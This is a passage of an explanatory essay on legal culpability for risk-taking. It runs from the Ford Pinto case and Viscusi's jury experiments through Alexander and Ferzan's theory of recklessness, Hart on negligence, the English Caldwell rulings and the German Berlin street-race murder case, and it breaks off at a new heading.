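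Grimshaw and Gray's family sued Ford. Justice Tamura (1981) described the evidence in the California appeal court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash, and in its own tests the tank leaked at 21 miles an hour. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour with a car as big as the one that hit Gray. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money.

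The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure, which was less than 0.05% of Ford's net worth. Gray's family received $559,680 in compensation but no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in wrongful death suits.

Many people know the case through an internal Ford memo. *Pinto Madness* (1977), in Mother Jones, said that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because a cost-benefit analysis had put a dollar value on human life and shown that the changes would cost more than they were worth. The magazine also published the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's analysts estimated that a design change would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns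 at $67,000 each, and 2,100 vehicle fires at $700 each. The total benefit was $49.5 million. The change would cost $11 a vehicle on 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million.

The figures are genuine, but the analysts were studying fuel leaks in cars that roll over, not in cars hit from behind, and they were not deciding whether to let Pinto drivers burn. Ford wanted the study because federal regulators were considering a new safety standard. According to a summary of the law professor Gary Schwartz's later investigation, in *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* on the litigation blog Overlawyered, the memo covered American cars in general and did not consider what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits.

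The economist Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that the memo was nevertheless part of the case against Ford in court. But Tamura relied on another document, a 1971 report recommending that Ford delay fitting its cars with "flak suits" or bladders for the fuel tank from 1974 to 1976. These would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The popular story therefore rests on the wrong memo, but jurors had good evidence that Ford had put off a cheap safety measure to save money.

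Economists have a different objection to the rollover memo, that $200,000 is far too little for a life. The analysis would have favoured the design change at any value above about $690,000. Viscusi thinks companies should use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers get an extra $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together get $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that $9.1 million figure when he wrote, and it is well above $690,000 even after allowing for forty years of inflation.

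The Pinto is a less clear case of unfairness than the chemical plant. Buyers shared in the savings, since Ford had set out to sell the car for no more than $2,000. But they could hardly have accepted a danger they did not know about, and Grimshaw was not a buyer. The Pinto was also not unusually deadly overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures from Schwartz in which Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. Their death rate in rear-end fires was higher than average, at 2.74 against 2.24. A fairness theorist could accept these figures and still blame Ford, because its managers knew of a particular danger to other people and could have removed it for a few dollars.

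### Juries and companies that weigh lives against costs

Viscusi worries that juries punish companies for doing the analysis at all, even when they do it well. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had a 1973 memo in which an engineer calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 a car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters: "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." (A judge later cut the award to about $1 billion.)

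Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether analysis itself was the problem in an experiment with 489 jury-eligible adults. Each group read a different version of a story about a car company. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million ($400 a car) on a better electrical system, but decided not to. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had changed its later models. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much. Viscusi (2002) tested two more versions on another 206 people.

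| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as federal regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

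The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi thinks this is backwards. He believes liability should depend on whether a company made a good decision about risk and cost. He also believes a sound analysis showing that a precaution was not worth its price should protect the company even from an ordinary negligence claim. He suspects that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

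He also thinks such verdicts make cars more dangerous. When General Motors investigated why it had taken so long to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, which it linked to at least 13 deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Viscusi argues that the company had learned from earlier verdicts not to carry them out. He infers this from their absence in the report, and General Motors may have had other reasons. He proposes a legal safe harbour. A company that followed federal procedures and used the government's figure for the value of a life could show its analysis to a jury, but the plaintiff could not use it against the company.

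Fairness theorists can read the same results as evidence that jurors noticed a real wrong. The company had decided, without asking anyone, that ten people's lives were not worth $400 a car, and it kept the savings or passed them on to other customers. Even if it had placed a higher value on life, the decision would not have been the company's to make. On this reading, the jurors objected to companies using risk studies to justify leaving people in danger, not to the studies themselves. This would fit the low award in the last version, where the company had used similar studies to make its cars safer.

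The experiment does not clearly favour either reading. Viscusi cites an estimate of about $7 million a life for that period, so a $40 million change that saved ten people was well worth making, and even an economist should have found the company negligent. But jurors seem to have paid little attention to the cost. In another version without an analysis, saving each life would have cost $1 million instead of $4 million. The result was much the same, with 92% favouring punitive damages and a median award of $1 million.

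The starting-point theory plausibly explains why the median award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company used a higher figure. It is less convincing for the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million, because both groups had already seen the $800,000 figure in the compensation award. Those jurors were probably reacting to how the company used the number. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the reaction unsurprising after the Pinto scandal. Training may also matter. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors, and that jurors applied the negligence rules especially badly when a large loss was unlikely.

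The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but not a significant one, while the companies that did an analysis had calculated the expected deaths. Under the Model Penal Code, that could be the difference between negligence and recklessness, so the jurors may simply have been punishing the companies that knew more. Jurors in an earlier case against General Motors, over a fire in a pickup truck, kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". This explanation fits even the version in which the company ignored its engineer's analysis, since the company still had the information. Viscusi could reply that knowingly taking a risk is not reckless if the risk is justified, and that jurors who punish knowledge give companies a reason not to analyze risks.

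## The view that only conscious risk-taking is culpable

The law professors Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that people deserve punishment only for risks they knew they were running, so someone who never noticed a danger deserves none, however obvious it was. The jurors who kept saying that General Motors "knew" were close to this view. Alexander and Ferzan built it into a theory of the whole criminal law in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), with contributions from Stephen Morse, and took up its harder puzzles in a sequel, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018).

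As retributivists, Alexander and Ferzan think the state should punish people because they deserve it, and never more than they deserve. They base desert on what people can control. A driver can choose whether to set off with bad brakes but not whether a child runs into the road, so they measure her desert by her choice alone and would punish her equally whether or not she hit anyone. Sandroni and Katz (2022), in *Redoing Criminal Law*, call the resulting reforms both commonsensical and "mindbogglingly radical".

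### One rule in place of four grades

Alexander and Ferzan would replace every crime in the code, and every grade of fault, with a single rule that people may put others at risk only if the good they are trying to do outweighs the danger. The good and the danger are weighed using the person's own estimates of how likely each is. Anyone who breaks the rule has shown "insufficient concern" for others, and the court only has to decide how insufficient it was. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), calls the basic idea "powerful and elegant" but rejects it.

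On this view, purpose and knowledge are kinds of recklessness. A man who blows up a cargo plane for the insurance money is reckless, and he believes the chance of death is close to 100%. Someone who shoots to kill is reckless for about the worst possible reason. Purpose and knowledge don't need separate grades of blame, because jurors already account for both when they weigh the risk a person perceived against the reasons for taking it. Even certain harm is not always culpable. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg is certain to maim the patient but has an excellent reason to do it.

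Alexander and Ferzan also drop the word "substantial", in line with their argument in *The Essence of Culpability*, so no risk is too small to be reckless if the reason for it is bad enough. In their example, Frankie drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. Her driving endangers other people very slightly, but only she benefits from the trip, so they consider the drive itself reckless. Simons agrees that people with especially bad reasons should not escape merely because the risk was small. But he thinks Frankie's drive would probably be justifiable if she dropped a friend at a shop on the way, because a small social benefit can justify a risk that tiny. Alexander and Ferzan keep the Code's requirement of a gross deviation, which spares people whose reasons almost justify the risk.

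In a review of *Crime and Culpability*, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith explains the method using the book's image of a pair of scales. The defendant's beliefs determine what goes on each side, and the court judges which side is heavier. Suppose a woman bombs a factory after hours, believing that it is probably empty and that it supplies most of the weapons for an unjust war. In fact, people are working overtime inside, making spare parts for cars. The court must take her beliefs as they were and decide, regardless of her own opinion, whether such a good reason would justify such a small risk to life.

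### What the four people believed

To measure the risk, jurors would work out the expected harm, but from the harms the defendant foresaw and the probabilities the defendant gave them. The driver who knows her brakes are failing might expect a 1-in-100 chance of killing a pedestrian and a 1-in-10 chance of doing $20,000 of damage to parked cars. If a death again counts as a $10 million loss, she believes she is imposing an expected harm of $100,000 plus $2,000, all to save a $40 taxi fare. (Pricing everything in dollars is a simplification, but Alexander and Ferzan do suggest that legislatures could fix weights for different interests and reasons.)

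The table applies the method to all four people who endangered a stranger, counting only the risk of death. It assumes that the driver who never checked his brakes thinks he is making an ordinary trip, with a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone.

| | Chance of death, as they saw it | Expected harm, as they saw it | Reason | Culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Wants the stranger dead | Yes, very |
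| Driver who knows the brakes are bad | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | Saving $40 | Yes |
| Driver who never checked | 1 in 10 million | $1 | Saving $40 | No |
| Ambulance driver | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | A better chance for the patient, worth $1 million | No |

Economists would recognise the calculation, and Simons compares the method to the Hand formula. But economists would blame the driver who never checked his brakes, because he didn't spend $100 to prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Alexander and Ferzan would not blame him, because the possibility of bad brakes never crossed his mind.

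Alexander and Ferzan would also have to clear the first driver if she had sincerely thought the mechanic was just trying to get more work and put the chance of a death at 1 in 2 million. The risk she perceived would then be worth only $5, although the pedestrian would be in exactly the same danger. On their view, beliefs can also make a harmless act culpable. Posner would not punish the man with the voodoo doll, but Lawford-Smith points out that Alexander and Ferzan could find such a person culpable for imposing a risk of death. She thinks this result is plainly wrong, though it is less strange given that he is trying to kill someone.

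Economists treat the shooter's motive as evidence that his act is wasteful, or that he will try again. Alexander and Ferzan hold that a bad reason makes the act itself worse, so they can blame the shooter more than the first driver without predicting what he will do next.

Alexander and Ferzan rely on the actor's own estimate of the risk partly because they think any other choice would be arbitrary. A man might drop a bowling ball off a building to measure the force of gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman thinks it is slightly smaller, and a window washer can see that hardly anyone is there. An all-knowing observer would not talk about risk, because he would know whether the ball was going to hit someone. Alexander and Ferzan see no reason to judge the man by any of these people's views instead of his own.

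Lawford-Smith replies that they have overlooked a familiar kind of probability, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Simons would use the risk that a reasonable person in the man's position would perceive. Under either standard, a court could tell the first driver that a mechanic's warning is good evidence and that she should have believed it.

### Whether one scale is enough

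Simons doubts that the new system would stay simple. Jurors would need help deciding which reasons count and how much. Alexander and Ferzan already sort reasons into evil, antisocial, trivial, decent and weighty ones, and they propose a sentencing matrix and official commentary. Simons expects the courts to end up with something like today's crimes, including one for shooting to kill and a lesser one for firing into the air.

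Simons also thinks a purpose to kill can matter more than the odds of success. Suppose Kim and Larry both want to kill the same man. Larry fires point blank, believing he has a 99% chance of killing him. Kim wants more of a challenge, so she fires her only bullet from across the room, believing she has a 30% chance. The risk Kim perceives is less than a third of the risk Larry perceives, but Simons doubts that she is significantly less culpable. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that wanting someone dead is such a bad reason that it outweighs the difference in risk. But then purpose would affect culpability in much the same way as it does in the Model Penal Code.

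Knowledge poses a similar problem because, in Simons's view, it differs from recklessness in kind as well as degree. Simons borrows an example from Leo Katz about a driver speeding to hospital. In one version, she knows she will kill a pedestrian but will save five passengers. In the other, she takes a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. Both versions save five lives for each expected death, but Simons thinks the certain killing is harder to justify.

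Alexander and Ferzan concede part of this. They suggest that society may be justified in building a tunnel that will kill several unknown people, but perhaps not if all the deadly risk falls on one known man who lives near the site and has a rare condition that makes the jackhammers fatal to him. This brings them closer to the fairness theorists, who care how a risk is spread as well as how large it is. On the other hand, lay subjects in Shen's experiment had trouble distinguishing knowing from reckless conduct, which is easier to explain if the two differ only in degree.

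Their scale also handles wilful blindness without a special doctrine. A courier who sees a 1% chance that his suitcase contains drugs, and doesn't look, does not know that it contains them. Alexander and Ferzan think it absurd to pretend he does, and would weigh the 1% against his reasons. Simons defends the existing doctrine on much the same grounds. If the courier doesn't look because he wants to stay in the gang and keep his illegal profits, his bad reason can make him about as culpable as someone who is 90% sure.

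### Why nobody can choose to notice

Alexander and Ferzan (2018) repeated their most disputed conclusion, that negligence is not culpable, in the opening chapter of the sequel. The first book illustrates it with Sam and Ruth, a self-absorbed couple giving a dinner party for people who could help their careers. They have just put their small child in the bath and turned on the water when the first guests arrive. Both realise that the child will be in grave danger if they don't come back, but they correctly judge that they have time to go down and say hello. They then become so preoccupied with making a good impression that they forget the child, with tragic results.

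Alexander and Ferzan deny that Sam and Ruth deserve punishment, because the couple never chose to put the child in serious danger. When they went downstairs, they thought they were taking no more risk than parents who leave a child with a sitter to attend a workshop, so that choice was not culpable. Once they had forgotten the child, they could not choose to remember, because nobody can decide to think about something without already having it in mind. They had to wait for the thought to come back, and it didn't. On this view, it makes no sense to say that they ought to have remembered, because people can't be expected to do what they could not do.

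People can still be culpable for an earlier choice. In another of the book's examples, a man driving home notices that his brakes are soft. He resolves to have them fixed, but knows he will probably forget by morning unless he writes himself a note. If he decides not to write one, he may be reckless at that moment, even if he remembers the next day. But if he arrives home to news that his father is deathly ill and forgets to write the note, he is not culpable. By the same reasoning, the driver who never checked his brakes might be culpable for deciding years ago not to bother with a brake test. If he never thought about having one, he is not culpable.

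Simons objects that the cause of the forgetting ought to matter. Suppose the man forgot to write the note because his accomplice called about a bank robbery they were planning. He would have forgotten the brakes just as completely as if his father were dying, so Alexander and Ferzan would have to excuse him too.

They also argue that courts have no sensible standard for what people should notice. A reasonable person who knew every relevant fact would always avoid the harm, which is too much to ask of anyone. A reasonable person who knew only what the defendant knew would also have missed the danger. They think any standard in between is arbitrary.

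Simons answers that the reasonable person has the defendant's actual beliefs, together with the powers of attention, inference and self-control that a community can fairly expect. Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, considers a mother who carelessly leaves her child in the bath to answer the door. If she had been reasonable all along, she would have thought about drowning before the bell rang, and would have chosen between leaving the child and missing the visitor, even though it may be impossible to say what she would know if she suddenly became reasonable on her way to the door.

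The legal scholar Susan Bandes attacks the psychology behind the control argument in *Is it Immoral to Punish the Heedless and Clueless?* (2009). Alexander and Ferzan assume that the law cannot influence negligent people at the moment they act, which Bandes thinks increasingly conflicts with findings in cognitive psychology and neuroscience. She also points out that their view rewards heedlessness, since someone who missed a well-known danger goes free while someone who thought about it and went ahead may not. She claims only that Alexander and Ferzan have ruled out punishing negligence on doubtful assumptions, not that punishing it is good policy. They could reply that even if punishment makes parents more attentive in general, Ruth may still have been unable to remember the bath that evening. But people who can learn to be more attentive have at least some control over what they forget.

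Simons also considers a version in which Sam and Ruth remember the child while talking to their guests, but reassure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream. They draw this grossly unreasonable inference because they care so much about their social standing. They did not consciously choose to reason badly, so it seems Alexander and Ferzan would have to excuse them again. Excusing them is harder to accept here than in the original case, because this time the parents thought about the danger and talked themselves out of worrying about it.

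Even if negligence is culpable, awareness of a risk could still make people more blameworthy. In *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, Greenberg defends awareness as the dividing line because someone who is aware of a risk is better placed to respond to it. This would explain why the first driver deserves a longer sentence than the second, without fully excusing the second.

### Sensing danger without spelling it out

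Few criminals would be culpable if culpability required them to think about each specific risk as they acted. People run red lights on impulse, without working out the odds of killing a pedestrian. Even a man who has carefully planned a murder may feel nothing but excitement as he pulls the trigger.

In *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), Ferzan describes people who know that what they are doing is "risky" or "bad" but do not think through why. She calls them opaquely reckless and argues that they deserve punishment because they chose to do something they knew was dangerous. But she warns that courts may treat them as more culpable than they are by grouping them with people who saw the danger clearly.

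In their 2009 book, Alexander and Ferzan count people as aware of a specific risk even if it is only at the back of their minds. One example is a driver, whom Simons calls Red, who runs a red light with only a vague sense that this is dangerous. If she would have realised after a second's thought that she might hit a pedestrian, they count her as aware of that risk. They argue that she must have meant something by "dangerous", and that whatever she meant was part of her choice.

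Simons compares Red to Green, who looks away from the road for a couple of seconds to put on a CD. Like Red, Green would see the risk at once if he stopped to think, but he seems merely negligent. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that Red had a conscious thought of danger and Green did not. But Green may have felt a twinge of guilt, and Red may have thought only that running a red light is against the rules. Such small differences in their thoughts hardly seem enough to decide which of them is a criminal.

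It is just as uncertain how much punishment Red deserves. She deserves a long sentence if she meant that she would probably kill someone, but very little punishment if she meant that she might hit a parked car. Simons doubts that there is always a fact about which she meant. People who do think in numbers can also miscalculate. Suppose Red expects a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 20% chance that a pedestrian she hits will be seriously hurt. The chance of a serious injury is then 2%, but if she adds the figures instead of multiplying them, she will believe it is 30%.

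If awareness of a risk at the back of the mind is enough for culpability, it isn't clear why a risk that someone has momentarily forgotten should be treated very differently. The person could bring either to mind, though recalling the forgotten one may take more effort. Simons concludes that the boundary between recklessness and negligence becomes a matter of degree, and that theorists should be debating what kinds of incapacity excuse people.

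### People who overrate their own reasons

Alexander and Ferzan argue that people are culpable only once they have created a risk that they believe they can no longer fully control. So an overconfident driver who speeds round a blind bend, sure that he can stop in time, deserves no punishment. Many drivers would have some doubt, and even a slight doubt would make them culpable to a small degree. But those with no doubt at all, who may well be the most dangerous, would go unpunished.

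Overestimating the benefits of a risk can also excuse people, if their mistake is about the facts. Suppose a doctor gives patients a dangerous experimental drug because she greatly overestimates its chance of curing them. Jurors must weigh her reasons as if the drug were as promising as she believed. If she instead knows that the drug is nearly useless but thinks her own fame is worth a few patients' lives, her mistake is about what her reasons justify, and it does not excuse her. Similarly, Sam and Ruth would be culpable if they had remembered the child, put the chance of drowning at 1 in 1,000, and sincerely decided that uninterrupted socialising was worth that risk.

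This distinction prevents terrorists from escaping blame just because they believe in their cause. But it fits badly with the control argument. Walen points out that callous people tend to think they already care enough about others. They cannot choose to change that belief at the moment they act, any more than Ruth can choose to remember the bath. If her inability excuses her, theirs should excuse them too, and then hardly anyone would be culpable for anything. Alexander and Ferzan admit in a footnote that they can do "no more than merely assert" that the two kinds of mistake are different.

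Walen considers, on their behalf, the reply that callous people know they are doing wrong and give in to temptation. That may be true of people who are basically decent, but someone who has reflected on her selfish values and embraced them will just think her critics are "sanctimonious fools". Walen argues that because we blame people who sincerely undervalue others' interests, we cannot believe that lack of control over a belief always excuses. We can therefore also blame people who unreasonably underestimate a risk.

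Alexander and Ferzan returned to the problem in the sequel, with a chapter on moral ignorance that discusses psychopaths, ordinary criminals and defendants who appeal to their culture. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak, in *Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan on Omissions and Normative Ignorance*, challenges their position but calls it a clear improvement on the first book. However, Alexander and Ferzan explain in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022) that the sequel was not an attempt to rethink their views.

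Even if Alexander and Ferzan could justify the distinction, courts would find it hard to apply. Lawford-Smith points out that judges cannot see into people's minds, and that defence lawyers will always argue that their clients thought the risk was tiny and their reasons for taking it were excellent. People will also have an incentive to convince themselves of this. If they succeed before they act, their beliefs are sincere, and Alexander and Ferzan must judge them by those beliefs. On their view, someone could still be culpable for deciding to deceive himself if he realised at the time that this might lead him to endanger others, but few people deceive themselves that deliberately.

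## The view that indifference and inattention are culpable too

Other theorists would blame at least some people who never noticed a danger, though they disagree about why. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought such people were to blame if they could have taken care and had a fair chance to do so. Others look for signs that the person did not care whether anyone got hurt.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart imagines a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws slabs into the street without looking. Hart thought courts should ask whether such a person failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken and, if so, whether he could have taken them, given his own mental and physical capacities. The workman could easily have looked, so he is culpable. If a brain injury had left him unable to think ahead, Hart would excuse him,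 although the people in the street would be in just as much danger.

Alexander and Ferzan object that nobody can choose to notice what has not crossed their mind. Hart answers that if anyone is ever responsible for anything, there is no general reason to exempt "omissions to think". *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) uses this answer as an epigraph. The same doubt about control arises over people who know what they are doing. A thief who gives in to temptation may generally be able to resist it, but nobody can prove he could have resisted at that moment. We blame him anyway, because he had the ability and a chance to use it. The driver who never checked his brakes could have booked a test on any day for years, so on Hart's view he is culpable too.

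### How English courts convicted two children

For about two decades, English courts treated some failures to think about a risk as recklessness, even when the person could not have done better.

Before that, the leading case was *R v Cunningham* (1957). A man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money in it, and gas seeped into the house next door, where a woman was asleep. The trial judge told jurors that "maliciously" meant "wickedly". An appeal court quashed the conviction because prosecutors had to prove that the man had foreseen a risk of this kind of harm and gone ahead anyway.

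The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dropped this requirement for criminal damage in *R v Caldwell* (1982). Caldwell had quarrelled with a hotel owner, got drunk and set fire to the hotel with guests inside. He said he had been too drunk to think about their lives. The Lords ruled that a person is reckless if his act creates an obvious risk and he either sees the risk and goes ahead or gives it no thought. Glanville Williams wrote in *Recklessness Redefined* (1981) that the ruling, taken at face value, was a "slap-happy repudiation" of a concept that lawyers had developed with care.

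Under Caldwell, the risk only had to be obvious to a reasonable adult. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl of low intelligence set fire to a shed by lighting white spirit. She was guilty under this test, although the court found that she had given no thought to the danger and that, as Greenberg recounts, it would not have been obvious to her even if she had.

In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. A jury convicted them under the *Caldwell* rule, which made no allowance for their ages. The House of Lords quashed the convictions, overruled *Caldwell* and again required awareness of the risk.

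The Caldwell rule went wrong partly because it left out Hart's second question. Under that test the girl would have been cleared, since the court had already found that she could not have recognised the danger. The boys are a harder case. Many 11-year-olds can work out that burning paper under a bin might set fire to the bin and then to whatever is next to it. Jurors who thought these two could have done so might also have convicted them under Hart's test, but at least on the basis of the boys' own abilities rather than those of an imaginary adult.

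Hart's test would not have corrected the rule's other fault, which was that it put people who failed to think about a risk in the same grade as people who knew of it. Williams complained in *The unresolved problem of recklessness* (1988) that Lord Diplock's leading judgment in Caldwell did not cite an earlier civil case on recklessness that he had helped decide. Another judge had relied on that case to say that it would be strange if "reckless" were defined more harshly for criminal defendants than for people being sued. *Mens rea*, a guide for law students, adds that offences against the person still required awareness, so the law protected property more than people. Someone who considered the risk and carelessly decided there was none also seemed to fall outside the definition, and could be acquitted while someone who never thought about it was guilty.

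English law still punishes some inattention. A man can commit rape, for example, if he believes without good reason that the other person consents. Greenberg suggests that punishing negligence may be justified when it protects something as important as life or sexual autonomy, but not when it protects property such as a shed.

### Caring too little

It is not obvious that someone deserves blame for failing to take care, even if they could have taken it. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, argues that Hart never explains why negligence reflects badly on the person. A concert pianist who fumbles an easy passage was able to play it, but nobody thinks less of her character. Greenberg would keep Hart's requirement that the person was able to take care and add a separate requirement about the quality of their will.

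Simons has a similar quality in mind when he writes about "culpable indifference". He doesn't mean having no preference, as when someone doesn't mind whether to watch television or go for a walk. He means a lack of proper concern for other people's rights and interests, which comes in degrees. Suppose one manufacturer studies a design thoroughly but wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks, while another skips the research because it wants to rush its product to market. The manufacturer that did the study knows more about the danger, but Simons considers it less culpable. (Viscusi's mock jurors tended to take the opposite view.)

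Simons thinks indifference should affect a sentence only if it affected what the person did. A reckless driver may hope that a pedestrian dies, but if he would have driven the same way without that hope, it should not add to his punishment. Otherwise the state would be punishing him for having a bad character.

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein compares two arsonists to show how much indifference can matter. One burns down her house to kill the man asleep inside and collect on his life insurance. The other burns down hers to collect the insurance on the house. She knows that the man inside will die, and that he would be gone if she waited an hour, but she can't be bothered to wait. Only the first intends a death, yet the second seems worse. Simons agrees that the second is more culpable than most people who kill knowingly, because she could so easily have got the money without killing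 anyone.

Simons resists the idea that indifference is simply a low valuation of life, which would make it easy to measure. A torturer who tries to keep his victim alive values that life, in a narrow sense, more than many murderers do, but he is no less culpable for it. Simons would have courts consider the person's goals, the alternatives and the facts the person could easily have learned, among other things. This is closer to how people judge one another, but it gives defendants little warning of what will count as culpable indifference, and Simons worries about vagueness and inconsistent sentences.

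In *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, Ingram applies a similar idea to people who never notice the danger, arguing that they are culpable if their failure reflects a lack of moral concern. He relies on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who discusses a woman who promises to return a book and doesn't. If severe depression has stopped her, she may care about the promise as much as anyone, so her failure doesn't count against her.

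Hart and Ingram would probably disagree about loving parents who forget. Suppose a father changes his usual route to give a friend a lift, forgets that his baby is asleep in the back seat, and leaves her in a hot car all day. He was able to remember and had hours to do so, so he may be culpable on Hart's test. But he would have given his life for her, and his lapse may not be evidence of how much he cared. Sam and Ruth are easier to blame for forgetting the child in the bath, because they were so anxious to impress their guests.

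Husak is unsure whether people who forget a danger are merely negligent. He suggests in *Negligence, Belief, Blame and Criminal Liability* (2011) that being aware of something may just mean believing it, and people believe many things that they aren't thinking about. If a guest had asked Ruth where her child was, she would presumably have said at once that he was in the bath. Perhaps she believed it all along, in which case she might count as reckless. That would weaken Alexander and Ferzan's argument, which uses the couple to show that negligent people are innocent. But a belief helps a person much less in avoiding harm if it doesn't come to mind when it is needed.

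### Whether awareness should mark the line

The philosopher Antony Duff would not use awareness to distinguish recklessness from negligence. On his account, reckless people accept a risk as worth taking, whereas negligent people would be pained to discover it. He thinks someone can accept a risk without noticing it. A man who attacks another so violently that death is an obvious danger may never think about death, but Duff takes the man's failure to notice the danger as a sign that he accepts it.

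Greenberg replies that this makes no sense, because accepting a risk is a way of responding to it, and nobody can respond to a fact they are unaware of. If you are hammering and might break through a neighbour's wall, you can stop because of that danger only if you know about it. If you stop because the doorbell rings, you are responding to the doorbell, not to the danger. Greenberg doesn't think awareness requires conscious thought. An experienced driver changes gear before a roundabout without saying anything to herself, but she is still aware that the roundabout is there.

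Duff could still argue that inattention sometimes shows indifference, and Greenberg agrees that it does. A man who doesn't notice that his story is embarrassing his partner may show that he cares too little about her feelings in general. But he has not accepted her embarrassment, since he doesn't know about it. By the same reasoning, the violent attacker may deserve as much blame as someone who saw the risk of death, even though he did not make the same choice.

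Greenberg thinks awareness matters because it gives people an extra opportunity to do the right thing. He compares a man who breaks a window while showing off a martial arts move beside it with a woman who fells a tree onto her neighbour's window because she didn't look where it would land. Both should have stopped, but the woman needed to notice the danger first, whereas the man was already aware of it. This makes him more culpable, other things being equal. Greenberg's account also explains why a building foreman can be reckless even if he hates exposing his workers to danger and does it only to meet a deadline.

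On this view, awareness is one reason for greater blame, but other considerations can outweigh it. Greenberg can therefore agree with Simons that the manufacturer that did no research may be worse than the one that did a study and got it wrong. Another reason he gives for criminal courts to usually require awareness is that punishing negligence restricts everyone's freedom more, because people must also worry about dangers they might have missed.

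### The Berlin street race

Duff took the idea of acceptance from German law, which requires it in addition to awareness. German judges treat someone as an intentional killer if he recognised that death was a possible and not entirely remote result and either approved of it or resigned himself to it for the sake of his goal. They call this conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*. The killer may be indifferent to the death or even regret it. Someone who recognises the same danger but seriously trusts that nobody will die is only consciously negligent. The Model Penal Code could classify both people as reckless, but in Germany the first might get life for murder and the second at most five years for negligent killing.

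This distinction decided a case about a street race in Berlin. At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two men were racing powerful cars down the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street in the city centre. One of them, whom the judgments call H., was behind, in the weaker car. Coming out of a bend, he saw a red light some 250 metres ahead, at a crossing where buildings hid the side street. He could still have stopped, but he pressed the accelerator to the floor. He entered the crossing at 160 to 170 km/h, more than three times the speed limit, and hit a car that was crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene.

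A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2018), quashed the convictions because the trial judges had found an intent to kill only from the moment the cars entered the crossing, when neither man could still have prevented the crash. A driver who accepts a death only once it is too late to avert it has not killed intentionally. The trial judges had also claimed that drivers of such cars feel as safe as they would in a tank or a castle, but the higher court found no basis for this generalisation. The claim mattered because a driver who expects a crash to injure him badly is more likely to trust that there won't be one.

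A second trial court again convicted both men, this time finding that H. had accepted the possible deaths while he could still brake. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction in BGH (2020). H. had told a traffic psychologist that he avoided running red lights there by day but took the risk at night. He knew he would not see crossing cars until it was too late to react. He wasn't wearing a seat belt, but he expected to hit the side of another car with the front of his own and escape with minor injuries. He had a wildly inflated opinion of his driving, but he could not seriously have trusted his skill when he knew no manoeuvre would help.

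H. argued that he could not have accepted a crash, because a crash would make him lose the race. The judges answered that he had knowingly pushed the risk to its limit because he had no other chance of winning. They quashed the other driver's conviction and ordered a new trial, since agreeing to race someone does not amount to agreeing to kill with him. The Federal Constitutional Court, in BVerfG (2022), declined to take up H.'s complaint and held that earlier rulings had made the distinction between conditional intent and conscious negligence clear enough, even though some borderline cases remain unclear.

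The line is still hard to apply. Judges relied on the extreme danger of H.'s driving as evidence both that he knew of the risk and that he accepted it. If great danger usually proves acceptance, requiring acceptance as well as knowledge makes little difference in the worst cases. It could matter more for the driver who knows her brakes are failing, since she might plausibly say she trusted that a short trip would go well. Alexander and Ferzan would give that trust no weight unless it lowered her own estimate of the risk.

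### Choosing not to know

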